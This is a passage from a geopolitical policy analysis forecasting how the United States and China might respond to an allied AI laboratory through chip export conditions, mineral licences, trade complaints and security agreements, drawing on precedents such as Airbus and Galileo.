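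The first large chip order would force Washington to decide how to respond. It would probably attach conditions before refusing outright, because Nvidia would want the sale and many officials would still expect the project to fail. The conditions might exclude Chinese staff and customers, allow inspections or restrict what the members could train. The closest precedent is the engine licence that Nixon approved with conditions in 1973, after an initial refusal. If the members could still buy chips without a licence, a new licensing rule would be the clearest warning. Otherwise, observers could compare how long Washington takes to approve the laboratory's order with how long it takes to approve one for an American company's data centre in the same country.

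Beijing might offer its own processors if Washington delayed, but Chinese chipmakers have a large domestic market to supply, so the offer could be small. If the American conditions excluded Chinese companies, Beijing could slow the mineral licences that the project's suppliers need. It began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in 2023, after allied controls on chip equipment. A delay that affected the laboratory's suppliers but not similar companies elsewhere would be good evidence that Beijing was targeting the laboratory.

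A first model several months behind the frontier would bring commercial complaints. Leicht thinks member governments might have to use protectionist measures to get their companies to adopt it. American competitors would complain to the US Trade Representative, as Boeing did, and the obvious sign would be a Section 301 petition about the laboratory's public contracts. American developers might also stop selling the laboratory their coding agents, which would be less visible but could do more damage at this stage.

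Chinese developers would compete directly with a model of that quality, most likely by releasing cheap open models, as they already do. If the members then barred Chinese models from public contracts, Beijing could penalise a single company, as it apparently did with Ericsson. If a company suddenly lost its Chinese contracts soon after such a ban, that would be evidence of retaliation, especially if companies from other members kept theirs.

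The historical cases are least useful for predicting reactions to an allied laboratory at parity, because neither Airbus nor Galileo threatened a lead that Washington considered decisive. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. American officials who believed this would have a strong reason to act before the allied laboratory caught up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* predicts that some actors will treat AI development as winner-take-all and refuse to let anyone else reach superintelligence first.

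Washington would therefore probably tighten chip exports and seek a security agreement at about the same time. It negotiated over Galileo once it accepted that the project would survive, which supports the prediction of an agreement. The installed chips would keep working during the talks, but the laboratory would need new ones to stay at the frontier. A signed agreement on testing and protecting models would indicate that Washington was bargaining, while cutting off processors or software updates would indicate that its security agencies had prevailed.

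Beijing would probably offer cooperation while trying to limit the laboratory's military value to the United States. The nearest precedent is Galileo, in which China took an interest while planning its own navigation system. Acceleration is also most plausible at parity, because a new competitor near the top reduces the leader's margin. Evidence of acceleration would be a budget increase or an earlier deadline that officials in Washington or Beijing justified by naming the allied laboratory.
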